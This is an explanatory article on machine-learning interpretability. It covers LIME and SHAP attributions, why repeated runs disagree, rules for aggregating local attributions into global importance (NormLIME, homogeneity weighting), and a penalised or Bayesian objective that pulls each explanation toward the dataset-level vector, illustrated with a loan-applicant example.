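# Regularising per-input feature attributions toward dataset-level importance

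## What are local attributions and global importance, and why combine them?

A feature attribution is a list of scores measuring how much each feature of an input contributed to a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Engineers, auditors and researchers use attributions to examine models too complicated to read directly, such as neural networks with millions of parameters. Several of the most widely used methods estimate the scores by randomly altering the input and recording how the model's output changes. The scores therefore contain sampling noise, and two runs on the same input can rank the features differently. One way to reduce the noise is to average the attributions of many inputs into one vector of importances for the whole dataset, then estimate each new attribution with a penalty for differing from that vector. The penalty makes the scores steadier, but it may also remove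 what is specific to the input being explained.

### One applicant and ten thousand

Suppose a bank uses a model that estimates the probability that a loan applicant will fail to repay. Income shifts the model's output by 0.20 on average over ten thousand applicants. A recent default shifts it by 0.02 on average, because few applicants have one. These averages form a global importance vector, written μ, which has one score per feature for a whole dataset or for one class within it.

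For a single applicant who defaulted on a credit card four months ago, the default adds 0.35 to the estimated risk and income adds 0.05. These scores are a local attribution, written β, which gives each feature one score for one prediction on one input. If the bank used μ to explain why it refused the loan, it would give this applicant the wrong reason.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, made the same point in general terms: features that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa. They also showed that local attributions can help people spot a flawed model. They trained a deliberately bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did, then showed its predictions to 27 graduate students. Ten of the students trusted the model before seeing any attributions, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow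 as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

### How LIME produces a local attribution

That experiment used LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs only the model's outputs, not its internals.

LIME first divides the input into d features that it can switch on and off. For a photograph, these are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. For a text, they are its distinct words. For a table, LIME by default cuts each column into four bins at the quartiles, and a feature counts as on when its value stays in the same bin as the original value. LIME then makes n altered copies of the input, called perturbation samples. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the image version, in which each superpixel has a one-in-two chance of being switched off, and LIME fills those switched off with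 their own mean colour. A row of ones and zeros, zᵢ, records which features are on in copy i. The default n is 1,000 for images and 5,000 for text and tables.

Next LIME runs the model on every copy and stores the output yᵢ, for instance the probability of "wolf" or of non-payment.

Some copies resemble the original closely and others hardly at all, so LIME weights them by proximity:

πᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ² / 2ν²)

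Here Dᵢ is the distance between copy i and the unaltered input, and ν is the kernel width. When ν is small, only near-identical copies have any influence, and increasing it gives distant copies more weight. For images, Garreau and Mardaoui give the default as ν = 0.25 with cosine distance, which depends on the share of superpixels that are off. With these defaults, a copy with half its superpixels off has a weight of about 0.5.

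Finally LIME fits a linear model to the weighted samples. This simple stand-in for the real model is the local surrogate, and its coefficients are the attribution:

β̂ = the β that minimises Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − βᵀzᵢ)² + λ‖β‖²

The first term measures how far the surrogate's outputs are from the model's. The second is a ridge penalty, λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues instead picked a fixed number of features with the Lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, then ran ordinary least squares on those features. The public software uses ridge when the user asks for no feature selection, and *Inpainting Insights* (2026) still describes weighted ridge as the default for images.

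Ridge already pulls every coefficient toward a fixed value, namely zero. The single-feature case shows how hard. Write s for Σᵢ πᵢzᵢ², the effective amount of perturbation data. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

β̂ = s/(s + λ) × (the unpenalised coefficient)

With 1,000 samples, a feature present in half of them, and weights near 0.5, s is about 250, so ridge with the default λ of 1 keeps 99.6% of the coefficient. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) likewise found that, over 100 runs with 5,000 samples each, ridge with λ = 1 gave results indistinguishable from no penalty. The coefficients visibly shrank only when λ reached 1,000.

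A different kernel reverses that conclusion. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023), a paper on changing how LIME samples, also takes 0.25 as the default width for images but puts Euclidean distance in the kernel, as Ribeiro and colleagues had specified for images. With 20 superpixels, a copy that lacks half of them has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and a copy that lacks one has a weight of about 10⁻⁷. This makes s tiny, so the penalty dominates and the attribution shrinks toward zero. Whether LIME's built-in penalty matters therefore depends on the distance function, the width and the number of samples, and few users check these settings.

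### Shapley values

The other common family of attributions comes from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it under the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over every order in which the features could be revealed to the model. Suppose the bank's model gives a risk of 0.10 with no information about the applicant, 0.20 given only the income, 0.50 given only the default, and 0.70 given both. Income adds 0.10 if revealed first and 0.20 if revealed second, so its Shapley value is 0.15. The default adds 0.40 if revealed first and 0.50 if revealed second, so its Shapley value is 0.45. The two values sum to 0.60, the gap between 0.10 and 0.70, whereas LIME's coefficients are not guaranteed to sum to this gap. Lundberg and Lee also proved that a weighted linear regression with a particular kernel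 and no penalty returns the Shapley values, and they called this version Kernel SHAP. The exact calculation needs every subset of features, about a million for 20 features, so in practice Kernel SHAP samples them, and its scores are noisy for the same reason as LIME's.

### Why two runs disagree

Each run of LIME draws a new set of perturbation samples, so each run fits its surrogate to different data. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the unpenalised coefficients settle around a fixed vector as the number of samples, n, grows, but their guarantee is of little help in choosing n. The number of samples it requires grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and with e^(4/ν²), and at ν = 0.25 the second factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. The rate for a related estimator, KernelSHAP, is less demanding in practice. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2021) computed the attribution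 of one census-income prediction 250 times and found that variance between runs, rather than bias, made up nearly all of the error. They showed that this variance falls in proportion to 1/n for an unbiased version of the estimator, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples.

Every sample requires a run of the model. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues, using 5,000 samples on a laptop, needed under three seconds to explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest, but about ten minutes for one prediction of Inception, an image network. In *BayLIME*, a Bayesian extension of LIME, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) found that the time for a later version of the same network grows linearly with the number of samples, n. On their hardware, a 20-second limit allowed about 100 samples. They ran LIME three times at n = 100 on one photograph that the network had labelled "Bernese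 mountain dog", and the runs highlighted noticeably different patches as the main evidence for and against the label.

That outcome is unsurprising. Garreau and Mardaoui work with images of roughly 100 superpixels, and with that many superpixels, a regression on 100 samples has about as many unknowns as observations.

Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because its kernel gives distant samples little weight. Tan and colleagues trace LIME's instability to the same kernel: when it gives nearly every sample little weight, few samples carry information. In their tests on ImageNet photographs, the top features of different LIME runs agreed poorly even with more than 2,000 samples. They instead drew samples close to the input, which gave stable attributions with 200 to 400. Sampling this way is therefore an alternative to borrowing from the dataset, and the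 case for borrowing is strongest when a user can make only a few queries and has already explained many similar inputs.

LIME's instability is easy to miss because a single run looks complete. In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), who work on credit scoring, note that practitioners often call the method once and accept the result. They propose repeating the call on the same applicant and checking whether the same variables appear and whether their coefficients agree.

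### Stability and faithfulness

An attribution is stable if it changes little when something that should not matter changes. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME variants, lists stability among five recurring problems and uses the term to cover several sources of change. Three of these need to be discussed separately here, because a method can fix one without fixing the others.

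An attribution method is stable to the random seed if repeated runs on the same input with the same settings agree. In the dog photograph example, the runs disagree. Taking more samples improves stability, as does anything that makes the estimate depend less on the samples.

Stability to the kernel width ν is agreement between runs that use different widths. Drawing more samples does not improve it, because the values to which the coefficients converge depend on ν. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, give an example in which the word "came" has a negative coefficient at a width near 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, and they know of no principled way to choose the width. Zhao and colleagues measure this kind of stability by drawing pairs of widths at random, dividing the distance between the two attributions by the distance between the two widths, and taking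 the median. It is the hardest of the three kinds to interpret, because a wider kernel describes a larger neighbourhood of the input, and a different score may be correct for that neighbourhood. *OptiLIME* (2020) reports that a wider kernel makes repeated runs agree better but makes the surrogate fit the model less closely.

An attribution method is stable to small changes of the input if its attributions for two nearly identical inputs agree. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that, without sampling noise, tabular LIME's attribution depends only on the bins into which the input falls. If an applicant's income rises by one euro, the scores stay the same unless the income crosses a quartile boundary, in which case they can change completely. Some sensitivity is legitimate here too, because the model itself may treat the two inputs differently.

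A stable attribution can still be wrong. Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how well an attribution reflects what the model does on a given input. A procedure that returned the same scores for every applicant would be perfectly stable in all three senses but wrong about the applicant with the recent default.

### How researchers measure them

For agreement between runs, two measures recur. Kendall's W compares complete rankings. If m runs each rank d features, and Rⱼ is the sum of the ranks of feature j over the runs, then

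W = 12 Σⱼ (Rⱼ − R̄)² / (m²(d³ − d))

where R̄ is the mean of the rank sums. Three runs that put three features in the same order give rank sums of 3, 6 and 9, and W is 1. Rankings that cancel out give equal sums, and W is 0. Because W uses ranks alone, two runs with the same order and very different scores count as perfect agreement. Zhao and colleagues add a second index for that reason, which measures how much each feature's rank varies between runs and gives more weight to the important features.

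The Jaccard index compares only the K highest-scoring features of two runs, dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. Tan and colleagues average it over all pairs of ten seeds, with K = 20, and LIME at its default width scores about 0.4, which corresponds to about 11 shared features. In an image with 40 superpixels, two random lists of 20 would share ten on average, for an index of about 0.33. Interpreting a Jaccard index therefore requires knowing both K and the total number of features.

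Faithfulness is harder to measure, because nobody has a list of the true reasons behind a neural network's output. *RISE* (2018) introduced deletion and insertion curves, which test the ranking against the model itself. For deletion, the experimenter removes features from the full image, starting with the most important, and plots the probability of the predicted class. If the model relies on the top-ranked features, the curve drops steeply and the area under it is small. For insertion, the experimenter starts from a blank or blurred image and adds features in the same order, so a larger area indicates a better ranking.

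The deletion and insertion curves can give conflicting results. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion favours sharp attribution maps and insertion favours spread-out ones. It recommends deletion because insertion starts from an image far from the real input. A method that blends in an average can change how concentrated the scores are, and so improve one curve with little change in how well the attribution tracks the model.

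Researchers can also build models whose behaviour has a known cause. Zhao and colleagues use image classifiers with a planted backdoor, a small visual trigger that forces a chosen wrong label. A faithful attribution should highlight the trigger. They score it from 0 to 1 by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the highlighted region and the trigger divided by the total area they cover. A highlight that just misses the trigger therefore scores 0, the same as one in the opposite corner. Ribeiro and colleagues ran a similar test on text classifiers that used at most ten words for any review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. Such tests give the clearest results, but the models behave more simply or strangely than most that people want to explain.

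### Borrowing from the dataset

Each run's attribution is, roughly, a settled value plus noise. The noise changes with every new set of samples, but the pattern across the dataset, once computed, stays the same, so an estimate based partly on that pattern varies less. Statisticians call this shrinkage, which means moving a noisy estimate toward a common value and accepting some bias in return for lower variance. Ridge regression shrinks toward zero. *G-LIME* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) shrinks toward the global importance vector instead, and balances closeness to that vector against a preference for few non-zero scores. The global vector should be the better target wherever inputs resemble one another, since it at least contains information about the model. The bias falls on inputs that differ from the rest. The applicant with the recent default has local scores of 0.35 for the default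 and 0.05 for income, while the global scores are 0.02 and 0.20. A weighted average of the two keeps the default on top only while the global vector has less than 62.5% of the weight. Above that, every run would wrongly give income as the main reason.

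## How are many per-input attributions turned into one vector?

Suppose the bank has computed local attributions for N past applicants and put them in a table with one row per applicant and one column per feature. The entry βᵢⱼ is the score of feature j for applicant i. To obtain μ, the bank must reduce each column j to one number, μⱼ. Researchers have proposed several rules for this, and the rules can rank the same features in opposite orders.

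An example with three applicants shows the differences. Income (feature A) has an attribution of +0.6 for an applicant who earns little, −0.6 for one who earns a lot, and 0 for one in the middle. Existing debt (feature B) has an attribution of 0.2 for all three.

### Averaging with and without the sign

The simplest rule is the signed mean:

μⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ βᵢⱼ

The signed mean gives income 0 and debt 0.2, so debt ranks first. It has the smallest total squared distance to the N local attributions, which makes it a natural target for a penalty on squared distance. Averaging also cancels sampling noise, because errors above the true score offset errors below it. But it cancels real effects in opposite directions too. Income scores 0 here even though the model relies on it more than on debt for two of the three applicants. Such cancellation is likely in tabular data, because LIME scores the applicant's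 quartile bin, and the high and low bins of one column often push the output in opposite directions.

Taking absolute values first prevents the cancellation:

μⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ |βᵢⱼ|

Income now gets 0.4 and debt 0.2, so the order reverses. However, noise no longer cancels. If a feature has no effect and its scores are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, their mean absolute value settles near 0.04, however many applicants the bank adds. It therefore helps to use more perturbation samples for the attributions that go into μ. G-LIME's official implementation is in the software library InterpretDL, whose tutorial *LIME Variants part2* uses 3,000 samples per image for this step and 500 for each later explanation.

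### LIME's square-root rule

Ribeiro and colleagues needed a global importance score for a different purpose. A user has time to inspect only a few explained predictions, so their algorithm, submodular pick, looks for a small set of cases that together cover the most important features. For text, they define importance as

μⱼ = √(Σᵢ |βᵢⱼ|)

The rule uses a sum instead of an average so that a feature that explains many cases ranks above one that explains few. The square root narrows the gaps between features without changing their ranking. Income gets √1.2 ≈ 1.10 and debt gets √0.6 ≈ 0.77.

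These numbers are no longer on the scale of β, since both would double with four times as many applicants of the same kinds. This doesn't matter for choosing cases, but the vector would need rescaling before it could serve as a target for local attributions. The evidence for the rule is also about choosing cases. Crowd workers picked the better of two text classifiers more accurately when submodular pick chose the examples than when the examples were random.

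### Correcting for common words

*Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) examines the assumptions behind the square-root rule. The rule treats scores from different inputs as comparable, although their size depends on the number of features in the explanation and on the model's predicted probability. It also treats frequent features as important. In text, words such as "the" and "is" can build up a large total from many tiny scores.

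Their "average importance" removes the advantage of frequency. It divides by nⱼ, the number of inputs in which feature j has a non-zero score:

μⱼ = Σᵢ |βᵢⱼ| / nⱼ

Income has a non-zero score for two applicants, so it gets 1.2/2 = 0.6. This rule assumes that a feature has a similar effect wherever it occurs. A word that determines predictions about hockey but barely matters elsewhere gets a middling score.

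To deal with such words, van der Linden and colleagues also propose a homogeneity-weighted importance, which favours features whose influence falls mainly on one class. They compute the square-root importance of feature j separately for the inputs that the model assigns to each class c, then divide by the total over classes to get shares p(c). The entropy of these shares is

Hⱼ = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

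It is zero if one class has all the importance and highest if every class has the same amount. The final score is

μⱼ = (1 − (Hⱼ − Hmin) / (Hmax − Hmin)) × √(Σᵢ |βᵢⱼ|)

where Hmin and Hmax are the lowest and highest entropies of any feature. The feature with the highest entropy therefore always gets exactly zero.

This can give odd results when there are few features. Suppose the model predicts non-payment for the low and middle earners and repayment for the high earner. Income's importance splits evenly between the two classes, for an entropy of 0.69, and debt's splits 59 to 41, for an entropy of 0.68. Although the entropies are almost equal, income gets 0 and debt keeps its full 0.77. This is less of a problem with a large vocabulary, because many of its words occur in only one class, which widens the range of entropies.

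### NormLIME

Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2020), in *NormLime*, weight each score by its share of the explanation it comes from. The share of feature j in explanation i is |βᵢⱼ| divided by the sum of all absolute scores in that explanation. Multiplying the share by |βᵢⱼ| and averaging gives

μⱼ = (1/nⱼ) Σᵢ (βᵢⱼ² / Σₖ |βᵢₖ|)

For the low earner, the absolute scores sum to 0.8, so income contributes 0.36/0.8 = 0.45 and debt contributes 0.04/0.8 = 0.05. The high earner's contributions are the same. For the middle earner, only debt has a nonzero score, and it contributes 0.04/0.2 = 0.20, four times its contribution for the other two, although its score is 0.2 each time. Debt's average contribution is 0.10. Income's is 0.45 because the formula averages only over explanations that use the feature. Including the middle earner's zero would lower income's average to 0.30.

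Squaring the scores reduces the effect of noise. The feature with no effect and a scatter of 0.05 gets about 0.003 from an explanation whose absolute scores sum to 0.8, compared with 0.04 under the mean absolute value. But NormLIME scores become very small when an explanation has many features. If 50 superpixels score 0.02 each, every share is 1/50 and every NormLIME score is 0.0004. Without rescaling, regularising toward this vector would pull local scores almost to zero, much as ridge regression does.

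Whether to include zeros in the average matters most for rare features. Suppose 5% of applicants have a recent default, which adds 0.40 to the predicted risk of each, and the attribution for this feature is zero for everyone else. The average attribution is 0.02 over all applicants and 0.40 over those with a default. For texts and images, averaging over only the inputs that contain the feature makes sense, because a local attribution covers only the words or patches that are present. In a table, every applicant has every column, so a target of 0.40 would also raise the attribution for applicants who have never defaulted.

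| Rule | Income (A) | Debt (B) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0 | 0.20 | Debt |
| Mean absolute value | 0.40 | 0.20 | Income |
| Square root of the sum | 1.10 | 0.77 | Income |
| Average over non-zero scores | 0.60 | 0.20 | Income |
| Homogeneity-weighted | 0 | 0.77 | Debt |
| NormLIME, non-zero scores only | 0.45 | 0.10 | Income |
| NormLIME, zeros counted | 0.30 | 0.10 | Income |

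### Losing the sign

Every rule except the signed mean produces magnitudes. A score of 0.45 for income indicates that the model often relies on income, but not whether income raises or lowers the estimated risk. Ranking features does not require this information, but in G-LIME, Li and colleagues use the global vector as a target for new local attributions, whose scores can be negative. In InterpretDL, users can build that vector with NormLIME or with absolute scores, neither of which can produce a negative number.

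Another high earner has a true income score of −0.6. Averaging this score with a target of 0.45 weakens it at any weight, and makes it positive once the target has more than 57% of the weight. The bank would then tell the applicant that a high income counted against the loan. Using the signed mean of 0 as the target would also weaken the score but could not change its sign.

The damage depends on the signs of a feature's scores across inputs. A feature that always supports the class is unaffected, because its scores equal their magnitudes. A feature that always counts against the class has a target with the wrong sign for every input.

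The text version of NormLIME in InterpretDL avoids part of the problem by dropping negative scores. A word's entry for a class then measures how strongly the word supports that class in the texts where its score is positive. But words that only count against the class have no entry, and words with mixed effects appear only to support it. Under this rule, income would get 0.45, which comes only from the low earner.

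### One vector for the dataset or one per class

With two classes, evidence for one is evidence against the other, and Ahern and colleagues regard a single vector as enough. With more classes, a single vector mixes features that matter for different reasons. They therefore also apply the NormLIME formula separately to the inputs that the model assigns to each class. Van der Linden and colleagues also define per-class versions of their rules, but their entropy weight still covers all classes.

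A class vector should be a better target for an individual case, since a photograph of a husky is compared with other huskies rather than with unrelated objects, but it is computed from fewer inputs. The InterpretDL tutorial uses 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so the model assigns an average of two photographs to each class. The tutorial explains the five most likely classes for every photograph, which raises the average to ten attributions per class. Four in five of these come from photographs for which the model preferred another class, and Ahern and colleagues' definition would exclude them. With so few attributions, a class vector can be nearly as noisy as the explanations it is meant to stabilise. If some classes have no results, the library's NormLIME code prints a warning that recommends computing more.

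### Matching features across inputs

All these rules assume that feature j is the same thing in every input. This holds for the columns of a table. Words match by spelling, although "fine" then has one entry for both fine weather and a parking fine. Single pixels can match if the images line up, as they do in MNIST, a collection of small, centred images of handwritten digits.

Superpixels do not correspond across images because LIME divides each photograph separately, so patch 7 may be snow in one and an ear in another. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that images would need a measure comparable across superpixels, such as a colour histogram, and left the problem to later work.

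InterpretDL solves it by grouping patches that look alike:

1. A pre-trained neural network turns the photograph into a grid of numerical features, which the library enlarges to the size of the photograph.
2. From this grid, the library computes one description for each superpixel.
3. It assigns each superpixel to the nearest of a set of group centres. These come from k-means, an algorithm that divides data points into k groups around k centres.
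4. It averages the importance of all superpixels that share a group and a class, and stores the result.

When a user later explains a new photograph with G-LIME, the library assigns the photograph's superpixels to the same groups and looks up each group's stored importance.

The global vector for images has one entry per kind of patch. Two patches of snow in the same group get the same target, whether they lie under the animal or on a distant mountain. The library also loads the same feature network and group centres whichever model the user wants to explain. If that model uses the difference between two textures that fall into one group, μ averages over that difference.

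### Tests of the aggregates

Researchers have tested these vectors mainly as descriptions of a model, by checking whether the model relies on the highest-scoring features.

Van der Linden and colleagues compared the rules by deleting words. They trained one network to classify 3,000 sentences from film, product and restaurant reviews as positive or negative, with 85% accuracy, and another to sort about 20,000 newsgroup posts into 20 topics, with about 75% accuracy. They then removed words from each test document in the order of the global ranking, up to 20 from a sentence and 50 from a post, and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. LIME's square-root rule did only slightly better than removing words at random, and no better for the first few words. With both of their own rules, the probability fell much more steeply at first. Average importance did slightly better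 on the reviews, and the homogeneity-weighted rule did better on the newsgroups, where a word can matter for one topic and be irrelevant to the other 19. The top words for each topic fit this explanation, because the square-root rule selected common words and punctuation marks alongside informative terms.

Ahern and colleagues tested NormLIME on MNIST, using a network with 99.04% accuracy. They recruited people with graduate degrees through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them four importance maps of the same digit at a time. Participants chose the map that best highlighted the pixels distinguishing that digit from the other nine. After excluding people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 83 completed surveys. NormLIME received 939 votes, or 57%, and LIME's rule received 438. VarGrad and SmoothGrad, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel in noisy copies of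 an image, received 151 and 132.

The preference is clear but weak evidence of faithfulness, because participants judged the maps by their own idea of what makes a 3 or a 9 distinctive, and a network may use other cues. The comparison with LIME is also not quite the intended one, because Ahern and colleagues took the square root of the summed squares, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues take the square root of the summed absolute values.

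In their other experiment, the researchers removed the least important features, retrained the network without them and measured the increase in error, averaged over five runs. With a good ranking, the error should hardly rise. Removing the lowest-ranked half of the pixels did not raise the error under NormLIME or SHAP, but raised it by at least about 0.25 percentage points under the other methods. When 60% or more were removed, SHAP and LIME did better than NormLIME. NormLIME had a larger advantage when the researchers removed outputs of the network's second convolutional layer instead of pixels. Removing 80% of these outputs did not raise the error under NormLIME, but raised it by 0.3 points under LIME. At 90%, the error rose by 0.45 points under NormLIME, 0.6 under LIME and at least 1.25 under the rest.

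Because this experiment retrains the network from scratch after each removal, it measures how much information about the digits the remaining features contain, not how faithful the ranking is to the original network.

A more direct check is to explain a model whose weights are known. Zokaitytė's master's thesis at Kaunas University of Technology, *Agreguoto LIME pritaikymo globaliam klasifikavimo modelių paaiškinamumui tyrimas* (2025), does this with logistic regressions on three tabular datasets: diabetes risk (21 features), German credit data (35) and types of forest cover (54). It compares each global vector with the regression's coefficients by rank correlation, where 1 means that both put the features in the same order.

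| Rule | Diabetes | Credit | Forest cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Square root of the sum | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| NormLIME | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Homogeneity-weighted | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

The first two rows are the same because nearly every feature in tabular data has a non-zero score for every input, so the sum and the average rank the features in the same order. The square-root rule therefore avoids the main fault it has on text. The sizes of the scores still differ. Zokaitytė scaled each vector to sum to one and measured its distance from the true coefficients, where 0 is a perfect match. On the diabetes data, the distance was 0.04 for the mean absolute value, 0.05 for NormLIME, 0.10 for the square-root rule and 0.21 for the homogeneity-weighted rule.

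The homogeneity-weighted rule works well for newsgroup posts but can be a bad choice for a table. Its poor result on the diabetes data probably has the same cause as in the example with three applicants. The data has two equally common classes, and every record has every feature, so each feature's importance splits almost evenly between the classes. The rule then turns small differences in entropy into large differences in score.

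The low correlations on forest cover are harder to interpret because the coefficients are an imperfect standard there. Most of that table's columns are yes-or-no indicators of soil type, and a rare soil can have a large coefficient while affecting few predictions.

Zokaitytė also ran a removal test on the three regressions and on three models built with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The test replaced the most important features with their averages, one after another, and measured the loss of accuracy. For four of the six models, replacing features in the order given by any of the four rules reduced accuracy clearly more than using a random order. For the credit and forest-cover regressions, the random order reduced accuracy more than any of the four rules' orders.

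The thesis also tested two refinements. The first gives more weight to local attributions whose surrogate fits the model closely. It reduced the distance on diabetes from 0.037 to 0.034 but changed little on the other tables. The second replaces the average with each feature's most common score. Combined with the same weighting, it raised the rank correlation on forest cover to 0.43 and lowered it on diabetes to 0.91.

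Aggregation made the results much more stable, though the gain depended on the rule. When Zokaitytė repeated LIME ten times on the same inputs for the XGBoost forest-cover model, two runs shared on average fewer than five of their ten top features. Across ten repetitions of the global vector, computed with the mean absolute value, the overlap was more than nine. For the XGBoost credit model, the Jaccard index between repeated global vectors was 0.85 with NormLIME and 0.74 with the mean absolute value. With the homogeneity-weighted rule it was 0.40, below the 0.48 for single LIME explanations of that model.

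## What objective pulls an individual explanation toward the global vector?

To use its global vector for a new applicant, the bank needs to change only the last step of LIME. When it fits the linear surrogate, it penalises coefficients for being far from μ instead of for being far from zero:

β̂ = the β that minimises Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − βᵀzᵢ)² + λ‖β − μ‖²

Only the second term is new. It adds up the squared gaps between the applicant's scores and the dataset-level ones, and λ sets the weight on that sum. At λ = 0 the global vector has no influence, and at a very high λ every applicant gets μ.

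Statisticians use the same objective to update a regression when new data arrive. *Transfer learning of regression models from a sequence of datasets* (van Wieringen and Binder, 2020) applies it to epidemiological studies whose data come in batches, using the estimate from earlier batches as the target.

### Solving for the attribution

Let Z be the matrix whose rows are the zᵢ, y the column of model outputs, and W a diagonal matrix of the proximity weights. At the minimum, the gradient of the objective is zero:

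−2ZᵀW(y − Zβ) + 2λ(β − μ) = 0

Moving the terms with β to one side gives

(ZᵀWZ + λI)β = ZᵀWy + λμ

and therefore

β̂ = (ZᵀWZ + λI)⁻¹ (ZᵀWy + λμ)

This closed form exists for any λ above zero. Without the penalty, ZᵀWZ has no inverse when there are fewer copies than features, and infinitely many attributions fit the samples equally well. The penalty selects the one closest to μ. Suppose two patches of a photograph are either both on or both off in every copy. The samples determine the patches' joint effect, say 0.60, but not each patch's share. If μ gives the patches 0.30 and 0.10, the penalised fit keeps that difference of 0.20 and, with enough copies, returns scores close to 0.40 and 0.20.

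A change of variable shows how the objective relates to LIME. Write δ = β − μ for the applicant's departures from the global vector, and rᵢ = yᵢ − μᵀzᵢ for the part of each output that μ fails to predict. The objective becomes

Σᵢ πᵢ (rᵢ − δᵀzᵢ)² + λ‖δ‖²

This is ordinary ridge regression with residuals in place of outputs. Suppose μ is 0.20 for income and 0.02 for a recent default, and the model's output for a copy with both features on is 0.40 above the baseline. The global vector predicts 0.22, so the regression fits departures from μ to the remaining 0.18. Any ridge program can therefore be used by subtracting μ's predictions from the outputs, fitting, and adding μ to the result. If μ is zero, the residuals equal the outputs and the method is LIME with its usual ridge penalty. InterpretDL's version of G-LIME fills the prior with zeros in its default setting, so it reduces to this case.

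A surrogate normally has an intercept, the output it predicts when every feature is off. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (Langseth, Hellton and Hammer, 2026) uses this kind of penalty for ordinary regression but does not penalise the intercept, because it depends on the base rate of the outcome rather than on any feature's effect. Fitting an intercept amounts to subtracting each feature's mean first. For a feature that is on in half the copies, this halves s, the effective amount of perturbation data, so the same λ pulls the explanation harder toward the global vector.

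### One feature

With a single feature, the matrices reduce to numbers. Let b be the fresh estimate, meaning the coefficient that the samples would give without a penalty. Then

β̂ = (sb + λμ) / (s + λ) = (1 − ω)b + ωμ, where ω = λ/(λ + s)

Suppose that a recent default adds 0.40 to the estimated risk on average among applicants who have one. For a new applicant with a default, LIME's samples give 0.10. With λ = 50 and s = 150, the global value has a weight of 0.25 and the attribution is

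(150 × 0.10 + 50 × 0.40) / 200 = 0.175

Ridge with the same λ would have given 0.075. The penalty here makes the score larger, which is why Langseth and colleagues call "shrinkage" a misnomer for its effect on coefficient size when the target is not zero. The penalty still shrinks the variance. If b has a standard deviation of 0.08 between runs, β̂ has a standard deviation of 0.06.

Any fixed number in place of 0.40 would reduce the score's variance by the same amount. The choice of μ affects only the bias, which is ω times the gap between μ and the true score. If the default's true effect on this applicant is 0.30 and the samples underestimated it, the pull reduces the error from 0.20 to 0.125. If the true effect is 0.10, the sampled estimate was already correct and the pull adds an error of 0.075. The formula gives 0.175 in both cases because nothing in it distinguishes an unlucky sample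 from an unusual applicant.

Langseth and colleagues tested whether the content of the target matters in regression. They asked language models to estimate the coefficients and used the averages as μ. As a control, they assigned the same numbers to the wrong features or flipped their signs at random. They concluded that the improvement in prediction came from the target's values for individual features, not from its overall size. They were predicting outcomes in new populations, so the result applies to attributions only by analogy, but the mathematics of the penalty is the same.

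With several features, the one-feature formula applies to each separately if the features are uncorrelated across the copies. This is roughly true of LIME on images when there are many more copies than superpixels, because LIME switches each superpixel on or off independently. With few copies, chance correlations appear, and pulling one score toward its global value also changes the others.

### The Bayesian reading

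Zhao and colleagues derive the same estimate from probability theory. BayLIME assumes that the model's outputs are normally distributed around the surrogate's line with precision α (one divided by the variance). It also gives β a normal prior, set before any sampling, that is centred on μ and has the same precision for each feature. This precision is written λ_B here to distinguish it from the pull strength λ.

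Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed outputs. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

(α/2) Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − βᵀzᵢ)² + (λ_B/2) ‖β − μ‖² + a constant

Multiplying by 2/α gives the penalised objective again, with λ = λ_B/α. The β that minimises it is the most probable one after sampling and, because the resulting distribution is also normal, it is the mean of that distribution too. Zhao and colleagues write this posterior mean as a weighted sum of the prior and the fresh estimate:

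β̂ = (λ_B I + α ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ λ_B μ + (λ_B I + α ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ α ZᵀWZ b

The two matrices multiplying μ and b sum to the identity matrix, just as ω and 1 − ω sum to one.

Since only the ratio λ = λ_B/α affects the scores, the pull depends on how well a linear surrogate fits the model near the input. With λ_B = 50 and a typical error of 0.1 in the surrogate's output, α is 100 and λ is 0.5. If the typical error is 0.2, α is 25 and λ is 2. BayLIME can estimate α from the samples, in which case it relies more on the global vector for inputs near which the model is less linear. This is sensible if the surrogate's errors resemble random noise, but if they come from a feature interaction specific to this input, the average over other inputs is a poor substitute.

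The Bayesian reading also lets us interpret λ as a number of imaginary samples. In the one-feature formula, λ enters in the same way as s, which measures the real data. Zhao and colleagues use the example of a numerical column whose perturbed values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each sample with full weight then adds about 1 to s, so λ = 50 is equivalent to 50 imaginary samples. For a superpixel that is on in half the samples, with a typical weight of 0.5, each sample adds about 0.25. In that case, λ = 50 is equivalent to 200 imaginary samples, and s = 150 corresponds to 600 real ones.

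One can add these samples to the dataset as d extra rows, one per feature. The row for feature j has √λ in column j, zeros elsewhere, and an output of √λ μⱼ. Its squared error is λ(μⱼ − βⱼ)², so the errors on the extra rows sum to the penalty. Ordinary least squares on the extended dataset then returns β̂.
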